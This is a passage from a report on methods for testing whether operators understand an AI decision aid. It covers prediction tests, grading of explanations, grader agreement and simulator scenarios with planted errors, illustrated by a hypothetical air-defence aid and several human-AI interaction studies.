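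The design has other limits. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. The rule was simple and the data artificial. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so any explanation that described the AI correctly also described the task correctly. Baer and colleagues propose varying these two kinds of correctness separately, which would show whether people notice a flawed rule when a correct explanation of the AI reveals it.

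### Giving credit for near misses

Marking predictions as right or wrong works less well when an aid chooses among many options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), 86 people predicted an AI agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses, on a board of 36 squares. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, researchers cannot tell from the marks who understands the agent better. A prediction of the agent's second choice also counts as no better than a prediction of its thirteenth.

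Koujalgi and colleagues proposed several ways to give partial credit. The most detailed, Loss in Value, uses the agent's own estimates of how good each option is:

Loss in Value = value of the option the agent chose − value of the option the person predicted.

In the game, an option's value was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. For the first move, the agent's best square had a value of 0.2118 and its second best 0.2009, so a person who predicted the second best was off by 0.0109. For the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same error was 0.0427, about four times as large, because the agent's decision was less close.

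The gains from partial credit were modest. When Koujalgi and colleagues marked predictions right or wrong, they found no significant differences between groups that saw different explanations. With a simpler version of partial credit, based on how the agent ranked the options, they found one significant difference. They found none with either method when they reanalysed data from another game with only four options.

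Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, found the measure more useful than right-or-wrong marking for spotting problems with an explanation. They compared two versions of an explanation display, with 69 people who each made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference between the versions on one prediction, while Loss in Value showed visible differences on six. One version listed the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. This list helped while the game continued as before, but when the game changed, people kept choosing from the outdated list. The researchers mostly identified these differences by looking at graphs, so some may be due to chance.

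Loss in Value weighs a mistake by the AI's estimate of its consequences, not by real-world harm, and it can penalise a wrong mental model only lightly. Suppose the tester asks which of Tracks B, C and D gets the most points from the air-defence aid. The answer is C, with 4. The operator with the wrong reading chooses B, which has 3, and loses only one point, whereas someone who chose D would lose three. But choosing B reveals the misunderstanding, and the difference between 3 and 4 points determines whether the aid recommends treating an aircraft as hostile. A tester can use Loss in Value for aids with many possible outputs, but should separately score the items that distinguish right from wrong mental models and set the penalties for dangerous mistakes independently of the aid.

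### Why good predictions may not carry over to decisions

A prediction test directs people's attention to the AI, but at work they are thinking about the decision they have to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether this difference matters. They used pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

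In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from the explanations. In the second, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal was above the limit, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
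| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this AI after the decision task | 37% | 63% |

The prediction task gave no reason to choose one kind of explanation over the other. In the decision task, people rejected the AI's wrong advice significantly more often when they saw similar meals. Preferences also reversed between the tasks. After making real decisions, most people preferred the kind of explanation that had helped them less in catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

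Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person making a decision can simply accept the recommendation. People found the ingredient lists more demanding, and the researchers suspect that many skipped the work and relied on the AI. A third study, in which 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, fits this account. Having to talk about the explanations probably made people pay more attention to them, and 8 of the 11 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

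The prediction task was also a weak test of understanding. It showed people the true fat content of every meal so that their knowledge of nutrition would not affect their scores. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have scored 75%, more than the 64% people averaged. When the AI's explanations were wrong, people predicted its answers only about 40% of the time. The researchers might have learned more about what people took from the explanations if they had included more of the AI's errors or compared scores with the 75% baseline.

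Different people did the two tasks, so the experiments can't show whether the people who predict an AI best also make the best decisions with it. They do show that the explanation that works better for one task may not work better for the other. If an employer wants to know whether operators will catch the air-defence aid's mistakes, this is reason enough to test their decisions as well as their predictions.

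### What a good prediction score shows

A high score is evidence about a person's mental model only for the kinds of case in the test. If an operator correctly predicts the aid's recommendation on several discriminating items, including tracks on which their own judgement differs from the aid's, the tester can conclude that the operator does not have the misunderstandings those items expose. The operator may still have a misunderstanding that nobody thought to test for, or may have memorised the answers, since there are only sixteen patterns.

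The score also does not show that the operator can say why the aid flagged a particular track. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the participants who predicted best could not name the rule. This may be acceptable for some jobs, since an operator who reliably anticipates the aid can notice when it does something unexpected. But predicting the aid is not enough for an operator who has to justify a decision to a commander or tell a colleague what the aid overlooked.

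A low score is ambiguous for different reasons. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 people across Baer and colleagues' four groups described only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it, so they may not have understood how to read the explanation. Others may forget what they learned or misread a question. Consistent errors are easier to interpret. If an operator expects the AI to flag every fast, descending aircraft and no others, the tester knows which idea the training needs to correct.

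## Asking people to explain the recommendation and grading the answer

An operator can predict the aid's recommendations well and still name the wrong rule behind them, so a tester who wants to know the operator's reasons has to ask for them. An open question such as "Why did the aid flag Track A?" requires the operator to come up with the causes unaided. If the tester offers "transponder", "airway", "height" and "speed" as possible answers, an operator who never thought of the transponder may pick it by luck.

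The main danger with open answers is that a fluent, confident speaker can sound right when they are wrong. An operator who misreads the recommendation can describe Track A as a textbook attack profile, fast and descending, while a colleague who knows that most of the points came from silence may stumble over the words. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues found a similar problem when people rated 240 answers written by language models for decisions such as whether to engage an approaching ship. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness for action, but only 2.4 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The study used AI answers and the raters did not check whether they were correct, but a tester listening to an operator can be misled in the same way.

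### What open answers show that multiple choice hides

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, used both kinds of question. They built a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups of job seekers fairly, and tested it online with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard scores each group on four fairness metrics and combines them into an overall score, using weights the user can change.

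Their test of understanding had nine questions. Fact questions asked what a metric means and carried 16% of the marks. Simulation questions asked, for example, what happens to the overall score if one metric gets worse, and carried 36%. Articulation questions asked people to explain something in their own words and carried 48%. The median score was 39.6% before people used the dashboard for its main tasks and 43.2% afterwards.

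One metric, the impact ratio, appeared in two questions. It is the rate at which a group gets job suggestions divided by the rate for the most privileged group. People chose the meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, and then explained the metric in their own words with the list still in view. These are the results from before the tasks:

| Multiple-choice answer | Full mark for own words | Half mark | No mark |
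|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40 people) | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong or "I don't know" (30 people) | 11 | 2 | 17 |

Of the people who chose the metric's correct meaning in the multiple-choice question, 40% scored zero when they explained it in their own words. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. That is probably part of the reason, but 11 people failed the multiple-choice question and then earned full marks for their explanation. The open question was more lenient in one respect, because people could earn full marks by saying that the metric compares a group with the most privileged group, even if they could not interpret a value of 0.75.

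Multiple choice also hid how many people did not know the answer. Four people wrote that they did not know what the impact ratio was, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" from the list just before.

People could do one of the dashboard's main tasks without understanding it well. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Time spent on the task predicted success, but test scores did not. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups at a glance, so users can find them without knowing what the metrics measure. However, 14 of the 28 people who failed gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and some of them may have spotted the bias. The test also covered only the dashboard and its metrics, not why the algorithm suggested a job to a particular person.

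### Think-aloud, explain-back and interviews

In a think-aloud exercise, operators say what they are thinking while they work. The tester hears their reasons before anyone knows how the exercise will end, but has to transcribe and analyse a lot of talk. Silence is also hard to interpret, since an operator who doesn't mention the transponder may have ignored it or thought it too obvious to mention.

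In explain-back, also known as teach-back, operators explain in their own words why the aid made a recommendation, as if to a colleague who has never used the aid. The listener should ask for clarification but not supply missing causes. An operator who can only repeat the display will struggle when asked what "fast, descending" has to do with Track C, which was slow and level.

A structured interview puts the same questions to everyone in the same order. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that this format lets researchers explore chosen parts of a mental model but depends heavily on their skill at writing questions. "Did the silent transponder matter?" gives the answer away, so the interviewer should start with "Why did the aid flag this track?" and then ask "Did anything else count?" before naming any input. A useful last question is whether the operator can imagine circumstances in which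 the aid would make a bad recommendation. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests a more general form of this question.

*Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The paper recommends using more than one method and describes 10 to 12 representative participants as enough for this kind of questioning. That many may be enough for evaluating a display, but a test that decides who may use an aid has to question every candidate.

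Explaining something also helps people learn it. An operator may notice halfway through an answer that speed and descent add up to only 2 points, and correct the mistake. This is good for training, but the tester should record the first account separately from any correction, because only the first shows what the operator understood when approving the flag.

### The after-action review

The US Army uses a similar kind of structured questioning in its after-action review, which it developed in the 1970s. *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2010) describes the review's purpose as ensuring that training exercises brought documented, standardised benefits to everyone who took part. The leader collects data during the exercise and then takes the group through what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change.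 The group agrees on an account of events before it discusses what went wrong, and finishes with a plan for future training.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Oregon State University adapted this method for judging an AI system. A facilitator explains the rules and the AI's objectives, then repeats a cycle of questions for each decision or group of decisions under review. The Army's version is a group discussion, but AAR/AI is for one person at a time, which suits a test because operators cannot copy their colleagues' answers. For Track C (silent, off the airway, level and slow), the cycle might go as follows.

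| Step | Question | Possible answer from the operator with the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| What was meant to happen | "What should the aid recommend, and what do you think it will recommend?" | "No flag for either. It's slow and level." |
| What happened | "What did the aid recommend?" | "It flagged the track." |
| Why | "Why did it do that?" | "It must have had a bad speed reading." |
| What to change | "What would you change about the aid?" | "It needs better speed measurements." |

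The opening question has two parts because an operator may expect the aid to recommend something the operator thinks is wrong. The "why" question has to come before the operator sees the aid's explanation, and Dodge and colleagues used the same order.

In the first study, 11 students watched an AI agent play a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The students knew this type of game but had not taken AI classes. They stopped to review every third decision and wrote on index cards anything they found good, bad or interesting. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical, and only one said the process did not help.

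Dodge and colleagues also rated the students' remarks on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of learning that starts with recalling facts. All 11 students reached level five, evaluation, at least once. But the ratings reflect the kind of thinking in a remark, not its accuracy. One level-five remark called the agent's choice of troops "actually a really good decision" because of the damage they did. This is a judgement about the game and does not show that the student knew why the agent chose those troops. The study also had no comparison group.

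Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, supplied one. They had 65 people look for faults in the reasoning of an agent that played the same game. Everyone saw the same explanations, which were diagrams of the moves the agent had considered and what it expected to follow. The diagrams contained ten faults, which the researchers had based on the agent's real mistakes and sometimes exaggerated. In one, the agent expected two new troops of a certain type in the next round, although the player's only building for that type could produce just one per round.

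A coin flip determined which participants used AAR/AI. Both groups predicted the agent's next move and described what it did, but only the AAR/AI group had to say why the agent did it and what they would change. That group also worked through the diagram one row at a time, answered questions about each problem they found, and could label the problem.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
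|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. A larger share of the AAR/AI group's reports were correct, so the group did not find more faults merely by reporting more problems. Based on the shares in the table, its members were about three times as likely to find any particular fault. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely, but this figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of the problems they reported were not among them.

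The experiment cannot show which part of the process helped, since the questions, the row-by-row search and the labels were introduced together. It is evidence that AAR/AI helps people find faults, but not that their answers to "why" accurately measure their understanding. Testers can still use its scoring, which gave one point for marking where a fault was and another for describing it correctly, or half a point for a partial description. An operator may be able to point to the transponder on the screen but not explain how it contributed to the flag, and a tester can score the two abilities separately.

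### Comparing answers with those of experts

In ShadowBox training, trainees work through a scenario that stops at decision points. At each stop, they rank several options and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The reasons matter because a trainee can choose the experts' option on quite different grounds.

*Measures for explainable AI* describes a shorter version, ShadowBox Lite, in which people read an explanation, list what is right and wrong with it, and compare their list with an expert's. In its example, participants read that a car's cruise control works out the car's speed from the rotation of the drive shaft. One participant objected that the cruise control does not detect the engine's speed. The explanation had not claimed that it did, so the comment revealed a misreading that a simple rating would probably have missed.

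Matching the experts does not necessarily show that a trainee understands the AI aid. Experienced air-defence officers might correctly agree that Track A is dangerous because it is fast and descending. A trainee who gave the same reasons would match the panel but still be wrong about the aid if it flagged the track for other reasons. The panel can set the standard for what to do about an aircraft, but any explanation of why the aid flagged it, including an expert's, has to be marked against the answer key.

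### The Personal Understanding Statement

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader proposal. It concerns people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system, usually based on a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the system is safe enough. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but this is less certain when teams work under time pressure and AI can generate a coherent document.

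Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker produce a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand enough to make a particular decision and support the claim with evidence from tests. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the person has to demonstrate five capabilities, illustrated below with the air-defence aid.

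| Capability | Question about the aid | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Why can the aid never flag an aircraft whose transponder replies?" | The other inputs add up to 3 points at most, and a flag needs 4 |
| Explain | "Tell a colleague why the aid flagged Track C." | Silence gave 3 points and leaving the airway gave 1, which reaches 4 |
| Predict | "A receiver fault makes every aircraft appear silent. Which of Tracks A to D will the aid flag?" | All four |
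| Challenge | "How could the aid come to flag a harmless airliner?" | For example, a power failure silences its transponder and it descends |
| Revise | "What if we raised the threshold to 5 to avoid flagging that airliner?" | The aid would no longer flag Track C either |

The statement also lists what the person does not understand, with how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. An air-defence operator can approve or reject a flag without knowing how a transponder encodes its reply. But not knowing how often the receiver wrongly reports silence may affect the decision, because a false report adds 3 points.

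The operator can close that gap without studying the receiver. Barrett and colleagues allow what they call warranted deference, in which a person relies on someone else's understanding, knows what part it plays in the decision and can give good reasons for trusting it. The operator might rely on technicians who have tested the receiver and can produce the results. Saying only "The technicians deal with that" would not be enough. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to judge long chains of deference, such as when a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

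A team of four tried out the method by playing experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. While drafting the statements, they had to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case themselves. One entry recorded no understanding of how the safety case's probability of 1 in 10,000 was derived, although the decision depended on it.

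The team devised tests but has not yet taken them, so nobody knows whether people who pass understand more or decide better. Some of the proposed criteria would also allow a fluent speaker to pass without understanding the recommendation. In one test, the decision-maker explains the safety argument to a colleague and passes if the colleague can restate it without further help, but a colleague can restate a false explanation just as easily if it is clear. In another, the decision-maker makes predictions about six hidden changes, and at least five must be "correct or well-reasoned", so a persuasive argument could make up for a wrong prediction. The decision-maker would personally grade some of the other answers.

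### A grading sheet for the air-defence aid

A grading sheet can keep graders from rewarding explanations for being long or confident. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends breaking each explanation into propositions, which are single claims such as "the descent added a point", and comparing them with an expert's. For explanations of the aid's recommendations, the grader compares the propositions with the answer key instead.

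The confident operator answers, "That was a textbook attack profile. It was fast, descending and heading straight for the base. Fast and descending is always enough for a flag."

The hesitant operator answers, "Well, the transponder was silent, so that's 3, and I think it needs 4. Something else must have counted, but I can't remember what."

| Item on the sheet | Confident operator | Hesitant operator |
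|---|---|---|
| Silence added 3 points | left out | stated |
| Descent added a point | stated | admitted gap |
| Speed added a point | stated | admitted gap |
| A flag needs at least 4 points | left out | stated |
| **Causes and rules stated correctly** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |
| **False causes and rules** | **2** | **0** |
| **Admitted gaps** | **0** | **2** |

A grader who counted only correct statements would give both operators the same mark. The other two totals show that the confident operator is wrong about when the aid flags aircraft and also wrongly believes that it receives an aircraft's heading. The hesitant operator's account is incomplete but contains no mistakes, and this operator knows what to look up.

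The grader should keep the three totals separate. Verheyden and colleagues subtracted half a mark for incorrect information on some questions, with a minimum score of zero. On their question about the overall fairness score, someone who made three correct points and one false claim would get 1 mark out of 2, the same as someone who made two correct points and no false claims. The total does not show which person holds a false belief. When participants explained two of the metrics, the rubric also gave them credit for saying that these were fairness metrics, which the question had already stated.

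Several rules keep the sheet fair:

- A cause counts once, however often the operator repeats it.
- True remarks that do not explain the flag, such as the aircraft's altitude, neither earn nor lose anything.
- An admitted gap has to identify what is missing. "There may be other factors" does not count, because anyone can say it about anything.
- The tester asks everyone the same closing question, "Is there any part of this recommendation that you can't account for?", so that modest people are not the only ones who mention gaps.
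- Graders work from a transcript without the operator's name or rank, and ignore hesitations and grammar.

Listing every input does not work either. An operator who attributes Track A's flag to all four inputs has named a false cause, because the aircraft was on the airway. The tester should also ask about several tracks. The operator with the wrong reading can name two real causes for Track A's flag, but speed and descent added nothing on Track C, so that operator will have to leave its flag unexplained or invent a reason.

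### Getting graders to agree

Two graders can apply the same grading sheet differently. One may accept "it wasn't talking to us" as a description of a silent transponder, while the other takes it to mean that the pilot did not answer the radio. Airlines have the same problem when instructors grade pilots in simulators. To make grading more consistent, airlines have instructors watch recordings of the same crews and grade them independently. The instructors then compare their grades with each other's and with a reference grade agreed on by experienced evaluators, discuss the differences, and grade more recordings to see whether their grades are closer. Comparing grades can also reveal that an instructor is stricter than the rest or gives almost everyone a middling grade.

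The percentage of cases on which two graders agree can be misleading, because they will agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two graders read 100 accounts and decide whether each one names the silent transponder. Both answer yes for 80 accounts and no for 5. Grader A alone answers yes for 10, and Grader B alone for 5. They agree on 85% of the accounts. Because A answers yes 90% of the time and B 85% of the time, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The graders agree mainly because nearly every account names the transponder, and they often disagree about the few that may not.

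When answers can receive several possible marks, weighted kappa treats a small difference between markers as less serious than a large one. In the study by Verheyden and colleagues, two researchers marked a tenth of the open answers and reached a weighted kappa of 0.73, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. One of them then marked the rest alone. Khanna and colleagues reported 80.6% agreement, but they used the Jaccard index, which does not correct for chance, so the two figures are not comparable.

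Agreement between graders also depends on what they have to judge. Nias and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. Alpha was only 0.23 for whether an answer proposed clear actions, 0.22 for plausibility and 0.13 for whether the answer showed its grounds. They attribute the low figures partly to real ambiguity in the answers. This is a reason for a grading sheet to ask whether the operator named the transponder, which a grader can check against the transcript, rather than whether the explanation was well grounded.

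Two graders may agree closely and still be wrong, since the same fluent speaker may impress both. The reference grades used in airline training help with this problem, and a tester can prepare the same kind of material for the aid. The practice set should include fluent explanations that give a false cause and halting ones that don't, all already marked against the answer key. A grader who gives the fluent ones higher marks needs more training before marking real candidates.

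## Simulator scenarios with a planted AI error

An operator can correctly explain an AI recommendation to an examiner and still approve a wrong one at work, because nobody there points out which recommendations to question. To test this in a simulator, the tester plants an error in the AI's recommendations, lets the operator work as usual, and observes whether the operator catches it.

### Building an event around one skill

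Airlines have trained crews in a similar way since the 1970s. In line-oriented flight training, a crew flies a complete simulated trip with the usual paperwork and radio calls. The instructor plays air traffic control and introduces problems but does not help, and the crew discusses the flight afterwards. Crews can make mistakes in these sessions without failing a check. Airlines use similar but graded flights for formal evaluation.

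A realistic flight is not necessarily a good test, since the crew may never need the skill the tester cares about. The US Navy's event-based approach to training, which dates from the 1990s, therefore starts with the skill:

1. Choose the skill, such as checking an alert against other instruments.
2. Script an event that people with the skill will handle well and people without it will probably handle badly.
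3. Before the exercise, list what a competent person should do, in terms that an observer can see or hear.
4. Have observers mark each action as it happens or fails to happen.

Observers who decide what counts as good performance only after the exercise may be swayed by how it ended, since a crew that lands safely looks competent. As on a grading sheet for explanations, each item observers score has to be specific, such as whether the crew looked up the engine temperature before shutting the engine down.

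### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, built a scenario on the same principles to find out how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route. They had already surveyed pilots and observed training to learn what caused trouble. With a flight instructor, they chose tasks and events that would bring out each kind of trouble and linked them into an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them with a data sheet that laid out the ways the flight might go.

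Of the 20 pilots, 14 had an average of about 1,000 hours flying with this kind of automation, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. At that speed, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and only three of them realised the omission when asked about it directly. The other four included the step at once, but a follow-up question about why it was necessary showed that one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it. An observer with a checklist would have scored this pilot's answer as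 fully correct.

The pilots also had to say how they would switch off the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away from other traffic during the final descent. Three knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Later the observer cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indications had been.

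Sarter and Woods found that pilots could sometimes recite facts about the system but not apply them in flight, a problem they call inert knowledge. An operator might likewise know that silence is worth 3 points but not think of it when a flag appears. However, the scenario mixed events with questions, and the pilots described the aborted take-off instead of performing it, so that result shows only what they said they would do. A test of whether operators will catch an error needs the error to occur during the scenario.

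### The false fire alert and the cues nobody saw

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, such as when an operator overlooks a hostile aircraft that the aid did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, such as when an operator approves a wrong flag.

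Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. In one event, a false alert indicated an engine fire, without the other signs of a real one. Mosier and colleagues report that when pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

These pilots may have been sincere. Someone who believes an engine was on fire, and knows what a fire looks like on the instruments, can easily come to remember seeing those readings along with the alert. Testers therefore cannot use an operator's later account to establish what the operator checked. An operator who approved a wrong flag may report having seen a steep descent that never occurred, and a grader who trusts the account will conclude that the operator weighed the evidence and made an understandable mistake.

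A tester can reduce this problem by recording what operators do during the exercise, including which displays they open, whom they call and what they say aloud. The tester should ask questions in a freeze probe, or at least before the operator learns how the event ended. The tester can also ask about several cues, some of which were absent, and compare the answers with the simulator's log. If an operator reports an absent cue, the tester should treat the rest of that account with caution, though the false memory suggests what the operator expects to accompany a flag.

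Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact and does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

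### Scripting an error for the air-defence aid

This scenario tests whether users recognise when the aid's inputs fit a harmless explanation. An airliner is flying level along its airway, too slowly for the aid to count it as fast, and its transponder is replying. The transponder then fails, which brings the score to 3. Two minutes later, the crew leaves the airway to avoid a storm. The score rises to 4 and the aid flags the airliner as hostile.

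The aid has applied its rule correctly to accurate inputs, but the recommendation is wrong. The operator has to be able to find this out, or the event will test only luck. The script therefore puts the storm on a weather display, keeps a track history that shows when the transponder stopped replying, and provides a civil air traffic controller who can identify the flight if the operator calls. The observer's sheet might list these actions:

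- The operator opens the track history or mentions that the transponder was replying until recently.
- The operator looks at the weather display.
- The operator calls the civil controller, or tries to reach the airliner on the emergency frequency.
- Within two minutes of the flag, the operator declines to label the aircraft hostile and tells the commander why.

Rejecting the flag is the right decision, but operators can reach it for bad reasons. An operator who distrusts the aid will reject this flag along with many correct ones, and one who guesses may reject it by luck. An operator who wrongly thinks the aid flags fast, descending aircraft will also be inclined to reject it, because the airliner is slow and level and the flag looks like a malfunction.

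The tester therefore needs a matched case in which the same advice is correct. Another silent aircraft leaves the airway, also level and slow, but the weather is clear and the civil controller has no record of it. In the script, this aircraft is an intruder. The aid receives the same inputs as before and gives the same recommendation, so an operator can tell the two cases apart only by using information the aid lacks.

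After each decision, the tester hides the aid's explanation and asks, "Why did the aid flag this aircraft, and what information was it missing?" The commander can ask this over the radio as part of the exercise. The table shows how different operators would probably respond.

| Operator | Airliner avoiding the storm | Intruder | Answer about the airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the basis and checks it | rejects the flag | accepts | "It's silent and off the airway. The aid can't see the storm." |
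| Judges the aircraft without understanding the aid | rejects | accepts | "I don't know, but that's an airliner going round the weather." |
| Distrusts the aid | rejects | rejects | "It flags all sorts of things." |
| Thinks it flags fast, descending aircraft | rejects | rejects | "It must have had a bad speed reading." |
| Guesses | either | either | a vague answer |
| Understands the basis but approves everything | accepts | accepts | "It's silent and off the airway." |

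The matched case reveals both distrust and the wrong reading, and the operator's answer to the question shows which one occurred. The answers also distinguish the operators in the first two rows, who make identical decisions. The operator in the last row would pass a written test on the aid but still label an airliner hostile.

One pair of cases is too few to rule out luck, since an operator who guesses will get both decisions right one time in four. With three different pairs, the chance of guessing all six correctly falls to one in 64. The order of the cases should vary between operators, and other tracks should separate them, because an operator who has just found one error will look harder for the next.

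Too many planted errors would spoil the test for the same reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who catches most errors in a short exercise full of them may therefore miss a single error in a month of otherwise correct recommendations. Long runs of correct recommendations make the exercise slower and more expensive, but also more like the actual job.

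*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) provides evidence that asking users where an aid goes wrong can reveal differences that counting their decisions misses. The study used data from 180 people who planned trajectories with an imperfect recommender. Showing information about the task and showing a one-sentence explanation led to equivalent agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the task information were better at identifying the conditions in which the recommender erred. The data on task information alone came from earlier experiments, so differences between the groups of participants may explain some of this result.

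### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A tester should report separately how often operators accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, because the overall share of good decisions can hide a failure to catch errors. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time. An operator who approves everything will make the right decision in 90% of cases, and so will an operator who accepts 90% of the correct recommendations and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. But the first operator accepts every wrong recommendation, while the second accepts one in ten.

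*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which an overall score would have hidden a serious problem. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

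| Result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Events missed, of six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |

The aid improved performance overall. But people who had it missed many more of the six events it failed to announce than people without it. They also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though reliable evidence against them was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. The participants were students with no flying experience, so trained operators might do better.

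The tester should also record the operator's judgement before the recommendation appears, in at least some cases. If an operator already thought that an aircraft was hostile, approving the flag does not show reliance on the aid. A change from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice is much stronger evidence of reliance. However, asking for a judgement first makes operators think about the case before they see the advice, which they may not do at work. The tester can compare cases with and without this step to see whether it changes how often operators accept wrong advice.

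Signal detection analysis uses the two acceptance rates to measure separately how well operators distinguish wrong flags from correct ones and how readily they reject flags. Suppose one operator rejects 90% of wrong flags and 50% of correct ones, while another rejects 50% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones. By the usual calculation, both distinguish wrong flags from correct ones equally well, but the first needs less evidence to reject a flag. More instruction about the aid might help both, but only the first seems to need persuading to reject fewer flags.

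Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this analysis in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

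Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence than the unaided group before saying that a theme was present. The estimated reduction was largest for the group that also saw an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group in this respect, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only a recommendation. If saying "yes" meant accusing a suspect, as in the forensic example that inspired the task, needing less evidence would lead to more false accusations.

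It is less clear whether the shift was harmful in the experiment itself, because unaided participants leaned strongly towards "no" and the recommendations may have brought those who received them closer to a neutral standard. Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task distinguished the cases better but were just as susceptible to the shift. They call these people experts, though they recruited from the general public rather than from a profession. Each person made only 20 judgements, ten of them in training, so the method would need many more cases to assess one operator.

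### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

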